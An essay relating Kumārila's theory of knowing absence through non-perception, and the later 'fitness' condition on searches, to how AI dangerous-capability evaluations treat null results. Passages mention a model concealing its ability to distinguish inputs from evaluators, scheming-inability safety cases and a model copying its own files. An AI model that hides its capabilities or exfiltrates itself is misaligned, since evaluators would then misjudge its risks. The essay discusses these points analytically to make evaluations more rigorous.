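# Kumārila's Anupalabdhi (Non-Perception) and the Claim That an AI System Lacks a Dangerous Capability

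## Testing for dangerous capabilities and knowing that something is absent

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Companies, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, often before a model's release. When they search for a capability and don't find it, they have to decide whether they can say that the model lacks it or only that they did not observe it. Philosophers in classical India argued for centuries over the general form of this problem, under the heading of *anupalabdhi*, "non-perception". Kumārila Bhaṭṭa, who wrote in the seventh century, held that failing to find a thing can be a means of knowing that it is absent, with the same standing as perception or inference.

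How evaluators word a null result, in which they did not observe the capability, matters a great deal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests before release "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Shanghai AI Lab (2025) used nearly the same words about biological and chemical risks from most of the models it studied. Both statements are cautious, but they suggest that a cleaner result would have ruled the danger out. However, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, that current tests are in general "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability.

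### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation begins with a threat, which includes an actor as well as a harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the path to a harmful outcome as a ladder. A state laboratory already has many of the rungs (staff, money and materials), while a novice has few. A model's skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on reaching the harm, and many impressive skills do not. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment does not provide the centrifuges. Evaluators therefore have to specify the outcome, the actor and the bottleneck before they know what to look for.

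Evaluators cannot test the threat itself, for example by letting a model help a stranger grow a pathogen, so they choose a safer proxy task that contains the difficult step. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, starts with models of the risk, derives proxy tasks from them, and then covers the settings in which the AI attempts those tasks and the results. The methods differ considerably in cost and strength of evidence, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Some evaluators compare models on standard benchmarks. Others test the particular skills whose absence experts think holds an attacker back. The report also describes simulations of a whole threat scenario, with safeguards around the test.

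The evaluators next try to elicit the model's best performance through prompting, tools, added software, more computation or further training. If this elicitation falls short, they can miss a capability. They then score the attempts against a criterion of success and, if people took part, against a baseline. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet.

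Finally, the developer compares the result with a threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes two thresholds that are used in sequence. The first marks an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were deployed without further safeguards. If a model crosses it, the developer uses the second to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to deploy the model or train it further. Every member firm of the Forum has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

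On this scheme, a null result can be a nonzero score that falls below the line. In that case, the evaluators failed to find ability at the level of the line. The result is also specific to the set-up that produced it. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues ask that evaluation reports document the version of the system, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure and the success criteria, along with the assumptions that connect behaviour in the test to risk in the world. A search can go wrong at any of these points without anyone noticing.

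### Why a success proves more than a failure

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that when a model completes a task, evaluators know for certain that it can do at least that much. They learn much less from a failure, because the model might have succeeded with other software or more training. Tests therefore put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

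Let *E* be the set of all the ways someone could get the model to attempt a task, including every combination of prompts, tools and rounds of extra training. "The model can do it" means that at least one member of *E* leads to success, and "the model cannot do it" means that none does. Evaluators can only try a sample of *E*. A single success proves that the model can do the task. If every attempt fails, the result supports the claim that the model cannot do it only if we also assume that the sample would have contained a success if *E* contained one.

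A success also has limits, because it shows that the model can do the proxy task, not that it can cause the real harm. As CSIS points out, the virus study concerned writing protocols, not producing viruses. In a separate trial, 153 people worked in an actual laboratory, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed a multi-stage procedure. The models may have given no useful help at the bench, they may have given some help that the trial was too small to show, or the participants may not have known what to ask. "We found no significant effect" is true in all three cases, but "there is no effect" is true only in the first, and only of the models in the trial, which dated from mid-2025 and which developers have since surpassed.

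*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a formal argument that searching harder would not be enough to give evaluators their upper bound. Evaluators and models can each tell some inputs apart but not others. A model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can ignore the extra ones and answer as a cruder model would. But a model cannot fake a distinction it is unable to draw, because it must answer two inputs in the same way if they look the same to it, and an evaluator who can tell them apart will see the failure. Behavioural tests can therefore establish a lower bound on what a model distinguishes, but not an upper bound unless the evaluators assume that the model cooperates. The theorem covers only the ability to distinguish inputs, which a task may require but which is not enough to perform it. It also describes only what a concealing model could do in principle, not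 whether any given model has the skill or inclination to do it.

Failed searches can still count as evidence. Barnett and Thiergart's specific complaint is that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the best a model can do. In ordinary life, people often know that they have searched well enough. Someone who looks into an empty cupboard knows that there is no bread in it, not merely that they didn't find any. There is a long Sanskrit literature on what that person has and the evaluators may lack.

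### Kumārila and the six means of knowledge

Kumārila belonged to Mīmāṃsā, a Brahmanical school that interpreted the Vedas, the ancient scriptures of Hinduism, and the rituals they prescribe. Little about his life is certain. Kellner (2005), in *Negation in Indian Philosophy*, places him in the early seventh century, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila* says he flourished around 660. According to legend, he studied at the Buddhist university of Nālandā and then used what he had learned to argue against the Buddhists. In a Tibetan version, the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti studies with him in disguise and then defeats him in debate. His main philosophical work, the *Ślokavārttika*, comments in verse on the opening part of an older commentary by Śabara. Prabhākara, who may have been his contemporary, read Śabara's commentary differently, and the school divided into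 the Bhāṭṭas, who follow Kumārila Bhaṭṭa, and the Prābhākaras.

Philosophers of this period framed much of their argument as a dispute about means of knowledge (*pramāṇa*), the processes that yield knowledge. Each school had to say which processes it accepted and argue that none was reducible to another. Beaulieu, in *Śālikanātha on Absence in the Pramāṇapārāyaṇa*, lists five that both branches of Mīmāṃsā accepted. Someone who sees a fire knows of it by perception, and someone who sees only its smoke knows of it by inference. Through similarity, someone who meets a wild ox in the forest learns that the cow at home resembles it. Testimony is knowledge from words, which for this school meant above all the words of the Veda. Postulation supplies whatever must be true for the known facts to fit together. In the stock example, Devadatta is fat but never eats by day, so he must eat at night.

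The sixth is the disputed one. Śabara had ended his list with "absence", explained as the absence of the means of knowledge. Beaulieu shows that the two branches read that phrase in opposite ways. The Prābhākaras took it to mean that absence is not a means of knowledge at all, while Kumārila took it to define one more. He began his chapter on the subject by saying when this means operates: where the five other means do not function to make known that an object exists, absence is the means of knowledge. Jha (1937), in *The Tattvasangraha [with commentary]* translates this verse from a later Buddhist work that quotes it to attack it. Kumārila calls this means *abhāva*, "absence", but "non-perception" is the clearer name because it distinguishes failing to find a thing from the thing's not being there.

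### The pot that is not on the floor

In the standard example, someone looks at a floor and comes to know that there is no pot on it. The floor is the locus, the place or thing searched, and the pot is the absentee, the thing missing from it. An absence always has an absentee, so the report "nothing is there" is incomplete until the speaker says what the search was for. The puzzle is how the person knows the pot is absent, since they see only the floor and the pot's absence has no colour or shape. Yet they have learned something about the pot that someone looking in the dark would not have learned. Kumārila's followers made that difference into a condition of fitness on the search.

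The rival schools agreed that the person knows there is no pot but disagreed about how. Nyāya, a school whose main interest was the method of proof, came to hold that the senses perceive the absence itself. The Prābhākaras, at least in Śālikanātha's ninth-century account, held that the absence of the pot is just an awareness of the floor and not of the pot. The Buddhists after Dharmakīrti held that the person infers there is no pot from the fact that they would perceive one if it were there and do not. Sharma, in *Epistemological Negative Dialectics of Indian Logic*, sorts the parties by whether they think absence is something real that a person can know. On that question Kumārila agrees with Nyāya and disagrees with the Buddhists and the Prābhākaras, the other half of his own school.

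The pot example became prominent later, and it can mislead. Freschi (2008), in *Abhāvapramāṇa and Error in Kumārila's Commentators*, observes that it fits badly into Kumārila's own classification of absences, which covers things that do not exist yet, things that have ceased to exist, the difference between one thing and another (a cow is not a horse), and things that could never be present, such as horns on a hare. A floor on which nobody has ever put a pot does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Uṃveka, Kumārila's earliest surviving commentator, already treats the pot as the obvious example, and no surviving text shows how it became one.

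Kellner concludes that Kumārila's theory served to account for the nature of reality and to establish philosophical and religious truths, and that explaining how people know in everyday life that something is missing was at best a secondary concern. For instance, he used it to deny that the Vedas had a human author or that any human being is omniscient. In each case he first argued that none of the other five means of knowledge reveals the thing, and then concluded that it does not exist.

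Applying Kumārila's account to AI is a new step, which neither his commentators nor the evaluators cited above have taken, and it needs justification. In the comparison, the model is the locus and the dangerous capability is the absent thing. Kumārila's scriptural arguments are in some ways closer to the evaluators' situation than the pot example is, because in both an opponent disputes the result and the absent thing is not something anyone could simply see. The comparison is weaker in other respects. A floor does nothing while someone inspects it, but evaluators learn about a model only from what it does in the test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes the related criticism that such tests record behaviour, while the safety claim concerns capabilities inside the model.

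Both cases involve the same inference. A searcher examines a locus for an absentee by a definite method, does not find it, and concludes that it is not there. Under what conditions is that conclusion justified?

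## Kumārila's case for non-perception as its own means of knowledge

Kumārila's first verse on absence, which introduces the sixth means of knowledge for cases where the other five fail, depends on a Mīmāṃsā view of objects. According to Kamalaśīla, an eighth-century Buddhist commentator whom Jha translates, Mīmāṃsā philosophers hold that every object has an existent aspect and a non-existent aspect. For example, a floor is a floor and also something without a pot on it. Perception, inference and the other three means make the existent aspect known, and the sixth makes the non-existent aspect known. Kamalaśīla adds that Kumārila has so far said only what the sixth means makes known, not what it consists of.

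Kumārila argues by elimination that non-perception is a sixth means of knowledge. People know that things are absent, and these absences are real. Neither perception nor inference could give them this knowledge, so they must get it in some other way. Advaita Vedānta also accepted non-perception as a separate means, while Nyāya, the Prābhākaras and the Buddhists rejected it. Modern scholars disagree about how much this argument motivated Kumārila. Freschi reports that John Taber takes the argument at face value and thinks it fits Kumārila's general policy of trusting cognitions as they appear. If "there is no pot here" is a cognition like any other, it should have a real object. Birgit Kellner finds none of the grounds compelling. She thinks Kumārila accepted the sixth means because his school already widely did, and then applied it to many more problems than his predecessors had.

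### Whether there is anything to know

The Bhāṭṭas hold that the absence of a pot is something over and above the floor. Denying this is the simplest way to avoid a sixth means of knowledge. Śālikanātha, the ninth-century Prābhākara, sets out the Bhāṭṭa argument before he attacks it, in the text that Beaulieu translates. If knowing that there is no pot were simply seeing the floor, people would "know" it even with a pot standing there, since they see the floor then too. An opponent might reply that it is seeing the floor in isolation. If this isolation is just the floor's own nature, the floor keeps that nature when someone puts a pot on it, and the problem returns. If it is a further property, which the floor has only while the pot is away, then there is something to know besides the floor, and the Bhāṭṭas call it an absence.

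This gives the Bhāṭṭa an extra object of knowledge, but not yet an extra means of knowing it. Kumārila sometimes argues directly from the object to the means. In two verses that Jha translates, he argues that the failure of the ordinary means must differ from perception because it is called "absence", and that people must come to know an absence, as they do a positive thing, through a means of the same nature as itself. Neither argument is strong. The name proves little, and testimony is an obvious counterexample to the principle that a means of knowledge must share the nature of its object. Beaulieu, in *Gaṅgeśa on Absence in Retrospect*, cites the Nyāya philosopher Jayanta (around 870), who mentions travellers learning from a trustworthy source that there are no thieves on the road. The travellers learn of an absence from a sentence, which is a positive thing. Kumārila never rules such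 cases out, so his theory depends on his arguments against perception and inference.

### What the failure consists of

In verse 11 Kumārila describes the failure itself as either the non-modification of the self or a cognition of something else. He holds that the self is permanent but changes its state, and that when people see a pot, their selves become knowers of the pot. Non-modification is the mere absence of this change.

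Śāntarakṣita, whose verses Kamalaśīla was explaining, rejects that condition in *The Tattvasangraha [with commentary]* as too easy to satisfy, because people who are asleep or in a faint also meet it. Their selves do not become knowers of the pot either, yet they do not learn what is missing from the room. A defender can reply that the self must at the same time be cognising the place as empty of the pot. The two Buddhists answer that non-modification would then be the same as the cognition of something else, so Kumārila had no reason to list both.

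Scholars dispute what the "something else" is. According to *Pramana Arthapatti and Abhava*, Kumārila means a cognition of the locus, so a person learns that there is no pot by cognising the floor, and Jayanta was wrong to take him to mean a cognition of the absence itself. The stock example of the pot on the floor cannot settle the dispute because it is a later illustration, as Kellner (1996) noted in connection with this verse in *There are no pots in the Ślokavārttika*. If Kumārila means a cognition of the floor, then people learn of the absence through ordinary perception, and it is harder to see why he counts a sixth means of knowledge. If he means a cognition of the absence, he has named the knowledge that the means was supposed to produce without explaining the means itself.

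Kumārila also thinks that a person must be in the right frame of mind to notice an absence. As Beaulieu reads him, people notice that something is absent only if they are searching for it or expected to find it. Countless things are missing from any floor, and people who come home do not notice that there is no pottery on theirs.

### Why the senses cannot perceive an absence

*Means of Valid Cognition Other Than Verbal Testimony* locates the main argument against perception in verses 18 to 26. Filled out with the standard theory of sense contact, which the Bhāṭṭas and Nyāya largely shared, it has three premises:

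1. A sense organ produces a perception only when it comes into contact with the object.
2. It can come into contact only with a physical substance, with something that inheres in a substance (the red of a pot), or with something that inheres in that (the general character of being red).
3. An absence is none of these.

So no sense organ perceives an absence.

*The Nyāya-Vaiśeṣika Philosophy* presents the objection that we find both the ground and the lack of a jug when we look at the ground, and neither when we shut our eyes, so there is no reason to say that we see only the ground. The Bhāṭṭa replies that people need their eyes to perceive the ground. Once they have perceived it and called the jug to mind, the awareness that there is no jug arises in the mind without further help from the senses, as Kumārila says in verse 27. Opening and closing the eyes therefore proves only that knowledge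 of the absence depends on a perception, which both sides accept, and not that this knowledge is itself a perception.

Nyāya's better reply is that the eye touches the floor and the absence of the pot qualifies the floor, so the person sees the floor as lacking a pot. Nyāya philosophers explained how we see colour in the same way. The eye touches the pot, not its colour, and the person sees the colour as belonging to the pot. Beaulieu concludes that on this account seeing an absence is no more indirect than seeing a colour. The account also explains why nobody sees the absences in the next village, since the eye must touch the place where the thing is missing.

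The Bhāṭṭas answered that the comparison fails because one thing can qualify another only through conjunction, as when a pot stands on a floor, or through inherence, as when a colour belongs to a pot, and an absence has neither relation to its locus. *Pramana Arthapatti and Abhava* adds that the Bhāṭṭa proposes no other relation, yet still treats the absence as real. This weakens his position considerably, because if nothing connects the pot's absence with this floor, Kumārila must explain how the absence can be an aspect of this floor and not of some other.

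According to Shah in *Indian Logic Part 01*, Jayanta was prepared to give up the first premise, accepting that the rule about contact holds for positive things but denying that it holds for absences. Neither side can easily refute the other here. Kumārila took the rule from cases of perceiving positive things, so his opponents need not extend it to absences, but they have no independent evidence that the eye can perceive an absence without contact. Kumārila's other argument avoids the question because it concerns absences that are no longer near the senses.

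### Noticing an absence afterwards

In verse 28 Kumārila describes someone who sees a place, goes away, and later remembers it. Asked whether something else was there, the person realises at once that it was not. In the example given by Pārthasārathi, an eleventh-century commentator, a man sits somewhere in the morning, and at midday, in a different place, someone asks him whether a tiger, an elephant, a lion or a king came by. He had not been thinking about tigers or noticed their absence, but now he knows that there were none. He cannot know this by perception, because perception grasps only what is present and in contact with the senses, and the morning's absence is neither.

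As Beaulieu points out, the case refutes the claim that perception is the only way to know of an absence. It leaves open a weaker claim, that perception is the most basic way and people know of past absences by some process that depends on it. To refute this weaker claim, the Bhāṭṭas had to explain how the man at midday gets his knowledge without relying on any earlier perception of an absence.

Jayanta denied that they could. He thought that the man did perceive the absence at the time and now remembers it. In his example, a visitor to the village of Gauramūlaka takes in, without being aware of it, the absence of everything that is not there. When someone later asks about a man called Garga, the visitor picks out Garga's absence from what he took in. Jayanta compares this to perceiving darkness without distinguishing which lamps are missing. The theory requires a very large memory. Sucarita,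 a Bhāṭṭa of the tenth century, objected that a visitor who had stored all this should be able to report any number of absences, but cannot. *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali* contains a related objection. People can take in a jar without forming any thought about it, because what a jar is does not depend on other things, but they cannot take in an absence this way, because what it is depends on the thing that is absent.

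Sucarita's objection also weakens the earliest Bhāṭṭa account, Uṃveka's. Uṃveka said that the person at midday remembers having failed to see the thing, although they were not aware of the failure at the time. But people fail to see everything that is absent, and Uṃveka has no explanation for why they store one such failure in memory and not the rest.

Pārthasārathi's solution was that the man learns of the past absence now, by trying to remember a tiger and failing, so he need not have stored anything negative. The failure shows this only if he would have remembered a tiger had there been one. Pārthasārathi gives the example of an assembly of thousands. If a lion or the king had come in, everyone would have noticed at once and could recall it at midday.

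Gaṅgeśa, writing for Nyāya in the fourteenth century, accepted that failing to recall is the basis of the knowledge but argued that the person has to reason from it. In his example, Caitra has left a house and someone asks him whether Maitra was there. Caitra thinks for a moment before he says no. If failing to recall produced knowledge by itself, he would have nothing to think about, and people in his position would never be mistaken or in doubt, as they sometimes are. Caitra must therefore notice that he does not recall Maitra and infer that Maitra was not there, since he would otherwise remember him. He notices this failure through the inner sense, which Nyāya classes as a kind of perception. On this account, the inference rests on perceiving an absence, so Gaṅgeśa can say that perception remains the basic way to know of absences.

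Beaulieu thinks Gaṅgeśa's account is the best available, with two reservations. As a defence of perception, it depends on the theory of the inner sense, which the Bhāṭṭas reject. It also fits Caitra's case better than it fits the tigers, because people asked about a king or a prime minister answer without pausing. Gaṅgeśa could reply that the inference is sometimes very quick. Pārthasārathi has no similar way to explain the pause.

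### Why absence is not inferred

*Means of Valid Cognition Other Than Verbal Testimony* objects to Kumārila that if people do not perceive the pot's absence, they presumably infer it: "I would see a pot if there were one, and I don't, so there is none". Kumārila says that people perceive the floor and remember the pot, but this alone would not tell them that the floor lacks a pot. They must also take into account that they do not perceive one, which is an inference according to the same work.

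Kumārila tried to close off this possibility by asking what the inference would start from. In Indian logic an inference needs a mark that always accompanies the thing inferred, as smoke accompanies fire. The pot cannot be the mark of its own absence. The floor cannot be the mark either, since floors sometimes have pots on them. That leaves the fact that the person does not perceive a pot, and against this the Bhāṭṭas argue as follows:

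1. To infer the pot's absence from not perceiving it, a person must know the rule that a perceivable thing which one does not perceive is absent.
2. To learn a rule that connects two things, a person must first have come to know both of them.
3. The two things here are a non-perception and the absence of an object, and both are absences.
4. So the person must have known of absences before they could make any such inference.

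If this is right, inference can extend people's knowledge of absences but cannot be where it begins.

Śālikanātha introduces an inferentialist into the debate who states the rule in a way that seems to avoid the difficulty. Wherever a perceivable thing exists, people perceive it, so where they do not perceive it, it does not exist. The first half mentions only pots and perceptions of pots, which anyone can observe together, and the second half follows by logic. The Bhāṭṭa in the text repeats that both terms of the inference are absences, which does not really answer the point. A better reply would be that to be sure people perceive every perceivable pot, one has to know that there have been no exceptions, such as a pot in plain view that everyone missed, and this is again knowledge of an absence.

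A further difficulty is that a person must know the mark to infer anything from it. Nobody infers a fire from smoke they haven't noticed, so a person who infers the pot's absence from not perceiving it must know that they do not perceive it. But not perceiving a pot is itself the absence of a perception. If they know of this absence by inferring it from another non-perception, they must know of that one too, and so on without end.

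Kumārila avoids this regress only if non-perception is not a premise. Sucarita therefore denied that people have to know of their non-perception for it to work. It would then be like the eye, which lets people see even if they know nothing about eyes. Kumārila makes a similar point in verse 44 of his chapter, which Kamalaśīla quotes in *The Tattvasangraha [with commentary]*. The Buddhists define inference as a cognition that arises from a mark with three features: it belongs to the subject, it occurs in similar cases, and it never occurs in dissimilar ones. But non-perception, Kumārila says, consists in a cognition not having arisen, and something that has not arisen does not need a cause.

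Śālikanātha used past absence to argue that the Bhāṭṭas face the regress themselves. Beaulieu illustrates his argument with someone who enters a room for the first time while its piano is away for repair. They know nothing of the piano and do not notice that it is missing. On their next visit the piano is back, and they realise that it was not there before. By then, their failure to see it is over. A failure that has ended cannot produce knowledge just by existing, just as an eye that no longer exists cannot enable anyone to see. They must therefore be aware that they failed to see the piano. But that failure is itself an absence, and Kumārila holds that absences are known only through non-perception, so it would have to be known through another failure to perceive, and so on. Beaulieu cautiously suggests that Pārthasārathi appealed to a present failure to recall in order to escape this argument.

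Śāntarakṣita also found a regress in the other half of verse 11. If non-perception is a cognition of something else, such as the floor, he asks how people know that this cognition has occurred. The Bhāṭṭas held that people do not perceive their own cognitions and have to postulate them. But postulating is itself a cognition, Śāntarakṣita argues in *The Tattvasangraha [with commentary]*, so people would have to postulate that one too. This is a problem only if people must know of their cognition before they can learn anything from it, which Sucarita would deny.

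### Seeing only the floor

The Buddhists and the Prābhākaras stopped the regress in another way, by identifying the non-perception of the pot with a positive state, the awareness of the floor. Dharmakīrti knew of the regress, as Beaulieu notes, and dealt with it by explaining non-apprehension as the apprehension of something else. To fail to see the pot is to see the floor by itself when one would also have seen the pot had it been there. This stops the regress because people don't need a further non-perception to know that they are seeing a floor.

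For Dharmakīrti, seeing the floor by itself establishes that there is no pot on it. The inference that follows justifies treating the pot as absent, which includes thinking and saying that it is not there and acting accordingly, for instance by walking across the floor without looking down. The inference is useful against someone who sees the bare floor but still refuses to treat the pot as absent. On this reading, the rule connects a kind of perception with a way of treating things, so Kumārila's complaint that it connects two absences no longer applies. The Bhāṭṭa can still ask what it means to see the floor "by itself", and whether Dharmakīrti can explain that without appealing to an absence again.

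The Buddhists also recognised inferences from one absence to another. *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2* gives two examples: there is no smoke in a place because there is no fire, and there is no *śiṃśapā* (a species of tree) because there are no trees. These inferences work only if the thing already known to be absent is the cause of the other thing or a wider class that includes it. The person must also have established that the fire or the trees are absent, which again requires that they could have been apprehended had they been present.

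Śālikanātha went further than Dharmakīrti and held that the absence of the pot is nothing but a state of awareness. He distinguishes three situations. People may be aware of the floor together with something on it, of only the floor when they could not have perceived the other thing (such as a tiny insect), or of only the floor when they could have perceived it. He calls this last awareness the other thing's absence. Even the Bhāṭṭas agree that people learn of the pot's absence only when they are aware of the floor alone and the pot is perceivable, so he sees no reason to suppose that this awareness reveals a further thing. There is no regress either, because he holds that every state of awareness makes itself known.

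The Bhāṭṭas' best objection is that people walking barefoot look carefully for small thorns and insects before they put a foot down. If the absence of thorns were only an awareness of the ground without an awareness of thorns, a glance would be enough. Śālikanātha replies that people cannot perceive small thorns at a glance. The search makes the thorns perceivable, and only then does an awareness of the ground alone count as their absence. This explains why people search, but it has the strange consequence, which Beaulieu spells out, that there is no absence of thorns until someone has looked for them. Śālikanātha could say that the search doesn't change the ground itself, only whether there is anything that deserves the name "absence".

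Śālikanātha has more trouble with absences as causes. Suppose someone is staring at an object on the floor and another person takes it away. The observer's awareness changes, and it is natural to say that the object's absence changed it. Śālikanātha cannot say this, because he holds that the absence is the new awareness, which would then have to cause itself. He says instead that the cause is the object's being in its new place or, when someone has smashed a pot with a mallet, the pieces. This is ingenious and may well be right. But when an opponent asks what it is for a thing to exist merely on its own, Śālikanātha answers that it is a "solitary" positive thing, and Beaulieu objects that this replaces one unexplained notion with another. The Bhāṭṭas' original question about the isolated floor is still open.

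### What the dispute changes for a null result

Applying these theories to AI is again a new step. Evaluators who did so would report the same result differently depending on which theory they held. Suppose a team runs a good test of whether a model can break into a computer network without help, and the model fails every time.

On Kumārila's theory, the failed search itself gives the team knowledge that the model lacks the ability. The test has to be good, but the team can know the answer without first proving that the test is good. This is plausible for people looking at a floor, but less so for a team whose readers did not watch the test and want to know why they should believe the result. Gaṅgeśa's objection to Pārthasārathi also applies here. Evaluators hesitate over their results and sometimes get them wrong, which is hard to explain if a failed search produces knowledge by itself.

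An inferentialist would ask the team for an argument with two premises, the null result and the rule that if the model had this ability, this test would have revealed it. Critics can then dispute the rule while accepting the test result. The team therefore has to answer Kumārila's question about how anyone learns such a rule. They cannot learn it from models that lack the ability unless they have some other way of knowing that those models lack it. They can run a positive control, checking that the test finds the ability in a model known to have it. This follows the positive version of the rule, that where the thing exists people perceive it, and has the same weakness, since a test that finds the ability in one model may miss it in another that has it in a different form. If Dharmakīrti is right about what the inference achieves, it supports a practical conclusion, that the developer may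 treat the model as lacking the ability, for example when choosing safeguards.

Śālikanātha's theory would give the most restrained report. The team would say that they tested the model under conditions in which they would have observed the ability if the model had it, and that they observed only other things. Calling the ability absent would add nothing. There would have been no absence to report before the test, and a second team with a weaker test would have none to report afterwards. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know more, because the danger depends on what the model can do for other people, not on what the evaluators were aware of. Śālikanātha allows for such facts, but they would have to be positive, such as what the model does when it reaches the difficult step.

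The past-absence cases have a counterpart too. Months after a test, someone may ask whether the model tried to copy its own files, which nobody was watching for at the time. Evaluators who search their logs and find no attempt learn something only if the logs would have recorded one, just as the man at midday learns something only if he would have remembered a tiger.

All the parties need a condition of this sort. Kumārila's first verse does not contain one. Taken literally, it implies that someone in a dark room would know that there is no pot there, because none of the five means reveals a pot. No philosopher in this debate defended that result. In the Bhāṭṭa position as Śālikanātha reports it, only the inactivity of a means suited to grasping the thing counts. Nyāya, Śālikanātha and the Buddhists all require that the thing be perceivable, which Beaulieu defines as meaning that the person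 would perceive it if it were there. Pārthasārathi and Gaṅgeśa put remembering in place of perceiving. The parties disagree about whether people must know that the condition holds, and about what they learn when it does. But none of them would let a team conclude anything from a model's failure to find a flaw in a program if the team had given it an empty file by mistake.

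## When a failed search counts: the fitness condition

Kumārila's followers supplied the condition that his first verse lacks and called it fitness (*yogyatā*). Nārāyaṇa Bhaṭṭa defined it compactly in the *Mānameyodaya*, an elementary textbook of Bhāṭṭa philosophy. LinguIndic's online catalogue entry dates the book to about 1600, more than nine centuries after Kumārila. Nārāyaṇa wrote the part on the means of knowledge. A later scholar of the same name wrote the part on the objects of knowledge, according to the foreword to *Mānameyodaya of Nārāyaṇa* (1975).

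### Everything needed except the thing itself

According to *The Theory of Anupalabdhi in Bhatta School of Purvamimamsa*, Nārāyaṇa holds that people learn of an absence when they fail to apprehend a thing that was fit to be apprehended. A thing is fit when every cause of apprehending it is present except the thing itself and whatever depends on it, such as its contact with the senses.

To see a pot on the floor, a person needs open eyes, enough light and an attentive mind. There must also be a pot, and the person's eyes must be in contact with it, which is impossible if the pot is absent. If all the other conditions are met and the person still sees no pot, only its absence can explain why. But if the lamp has gone out, the darkness would explain it just as well, so the person can't tell whether a pot is there.

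Nārāyaṇa needs both of his exceptions. If he counted the pot among the causes that must be present, a search could be fit only where there was a pot, and nobody could learn that the pot was missing. The same would happen if he required contact between the eye and the pot.

Nyāya philosophers usually state the condition as a conditional: if there were a pot here, I would see it, as I see the floor. Nārāyaṇa argues that this is the same as fitness, because someone who says they would see a pot if there were one is saying that everything else needed to see it is already present. The comparison with the floor is useful because seeing the floor is evidence that the person's eyes are open and that the light is good enough to see objects of a certain size.

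Nārāyaṇa also uses fitness in the dispute over whether people perceive absences. Udayana, a tenth-century Nyāya philosopher, had argued that the eye's role does not end with seeing the floor, so the eye is still available to perceive the pot's absence. Nārāyaṇa replies that the eye's role here is to establish fitness, which Nyāya also requires. So even though people have to use their eyes to find out that there is no pot, this does not prove that they see its absence.

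The list of causes and the conditional usually agree, but sometimes every cause on the list is present and the conditional is still false. Suppose a householder with open eyes looks attentively for a thief in a lamplit room and sees nobody. If a thief had been there, he would have put out the lamp, and the householder would not have seen him. The list guarantees the conditional only if the thing's presence would have left the other causes unchanged. This is a safe assumption about pots, which do not interfere with lamps. In general, though, a searcher needs the conditional to be true, and the list is a way of checking it.

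The Sanskrit term for fit non-perception, *yogyānupalabdhi*, is ambiguous. It can mean that someone fails to perceive a fit thing, or that the failure itself is fit. Sharma (1961) explains in *The Theory of Negation in Indian Logic* that if fitness belonged only to the thing, a blind man could learn that there is no pot in front of him just by not seeing one, since pots are visible. Pārthasārathi, the eleventh-century commentator, therefore applied the condition to the means of knowledge, which must be one that could have revealed the thing to this searcher in this place.

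The condition also covers searches that do not use the senses. Pārthasārathi applied it to memory, as in his example of the tiger that everyone would have remembered. In Beaulieu's contrasting case, someone who has not slept looks at a list of random numbers for less than a minute. A week later, again without sleep, they try to recall whether 73 was on it. They do not recall it, but they learn nothing from this, because they probably would not have recalled it even if it had been there.

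Nārāyaṇa extends the condition to inference. People infer what an animal sees from how it moves, since it approaches what it wants and avoids what it does not. During the day an owl sits still even when its enemies, the crows, come near, so no one can infer from its behaviour that it sees them. Nārāyaṇa concludes from this failure of inference that the owl does not see by day. But owls can see in daylight, and sitting still helps them avoid notice. For the owl's stillness to show that it cannot see, an owl that could see would have to move. Nārāyaṇa's example shows how easily someone can think this condition holds when it does not.

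The Buddhists were more careful about a similar inference, from a missing effect to a missing cause. There can be fire without smoke, as in Sharma's example of a red-hot iron ball. Dharmakīrti therefore held that someone who sees no smoke may conclude only that there is no fire whose power to produce smoke is unobstructed. His commentator Dharmottara describes a man on a palace roof who cannot see the courtyard floor but can see that the air above it, between the tops of the walls, is clear. The man may conclude that no smoking fire is burning in the courtyard, but there might still be glowing metal.

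### Who added the condition

Kumārila did not define fitness. Sharma argues that he did not even use the word *anupalabdhi* for his sixth means of knowledge, which he called *abhāva* ("absence"), and that modern historians such as Dasgupta and Radhakrishnan were wrong to attribute the term to him. Sharma suspects that a printed edition of Pārthasārathi's *Śāstradīpikā* helped spread the mistake. Its editor put *anupalabdhi* in the page headings of a chapter whose closing words give its subject as *abhāva*.

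Kellner's finding that everyday absences were at best a secondary concern for Kumārila helps explain why he left the condition out. He mainly wanted to show that the Veda had no author, so he had little occasion to discuss whether there was enough light or the observer's eyes were open. Beaulieu nevertheless takes Kumārila's theory to be about perceptible things only. This reading is charitable, but it probably captures what Kumārila would have said if asked about a dark room.

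The idea is older than Kumārila. Vātsyāyana, a Nyāya commentator of the late fifth century, described how someone who perceives one thing concludes that another is missing. *Negation in Indian Philosophy* presents the reasoning this way: the person thinks that if the other thing existed here, they would have to cognise it just as they cognise the first, and since they do not, they conclude that it does not exist. This is the conditional version of fitness, although Vātsyāyana did not work out what must hold for the conditional to be true.

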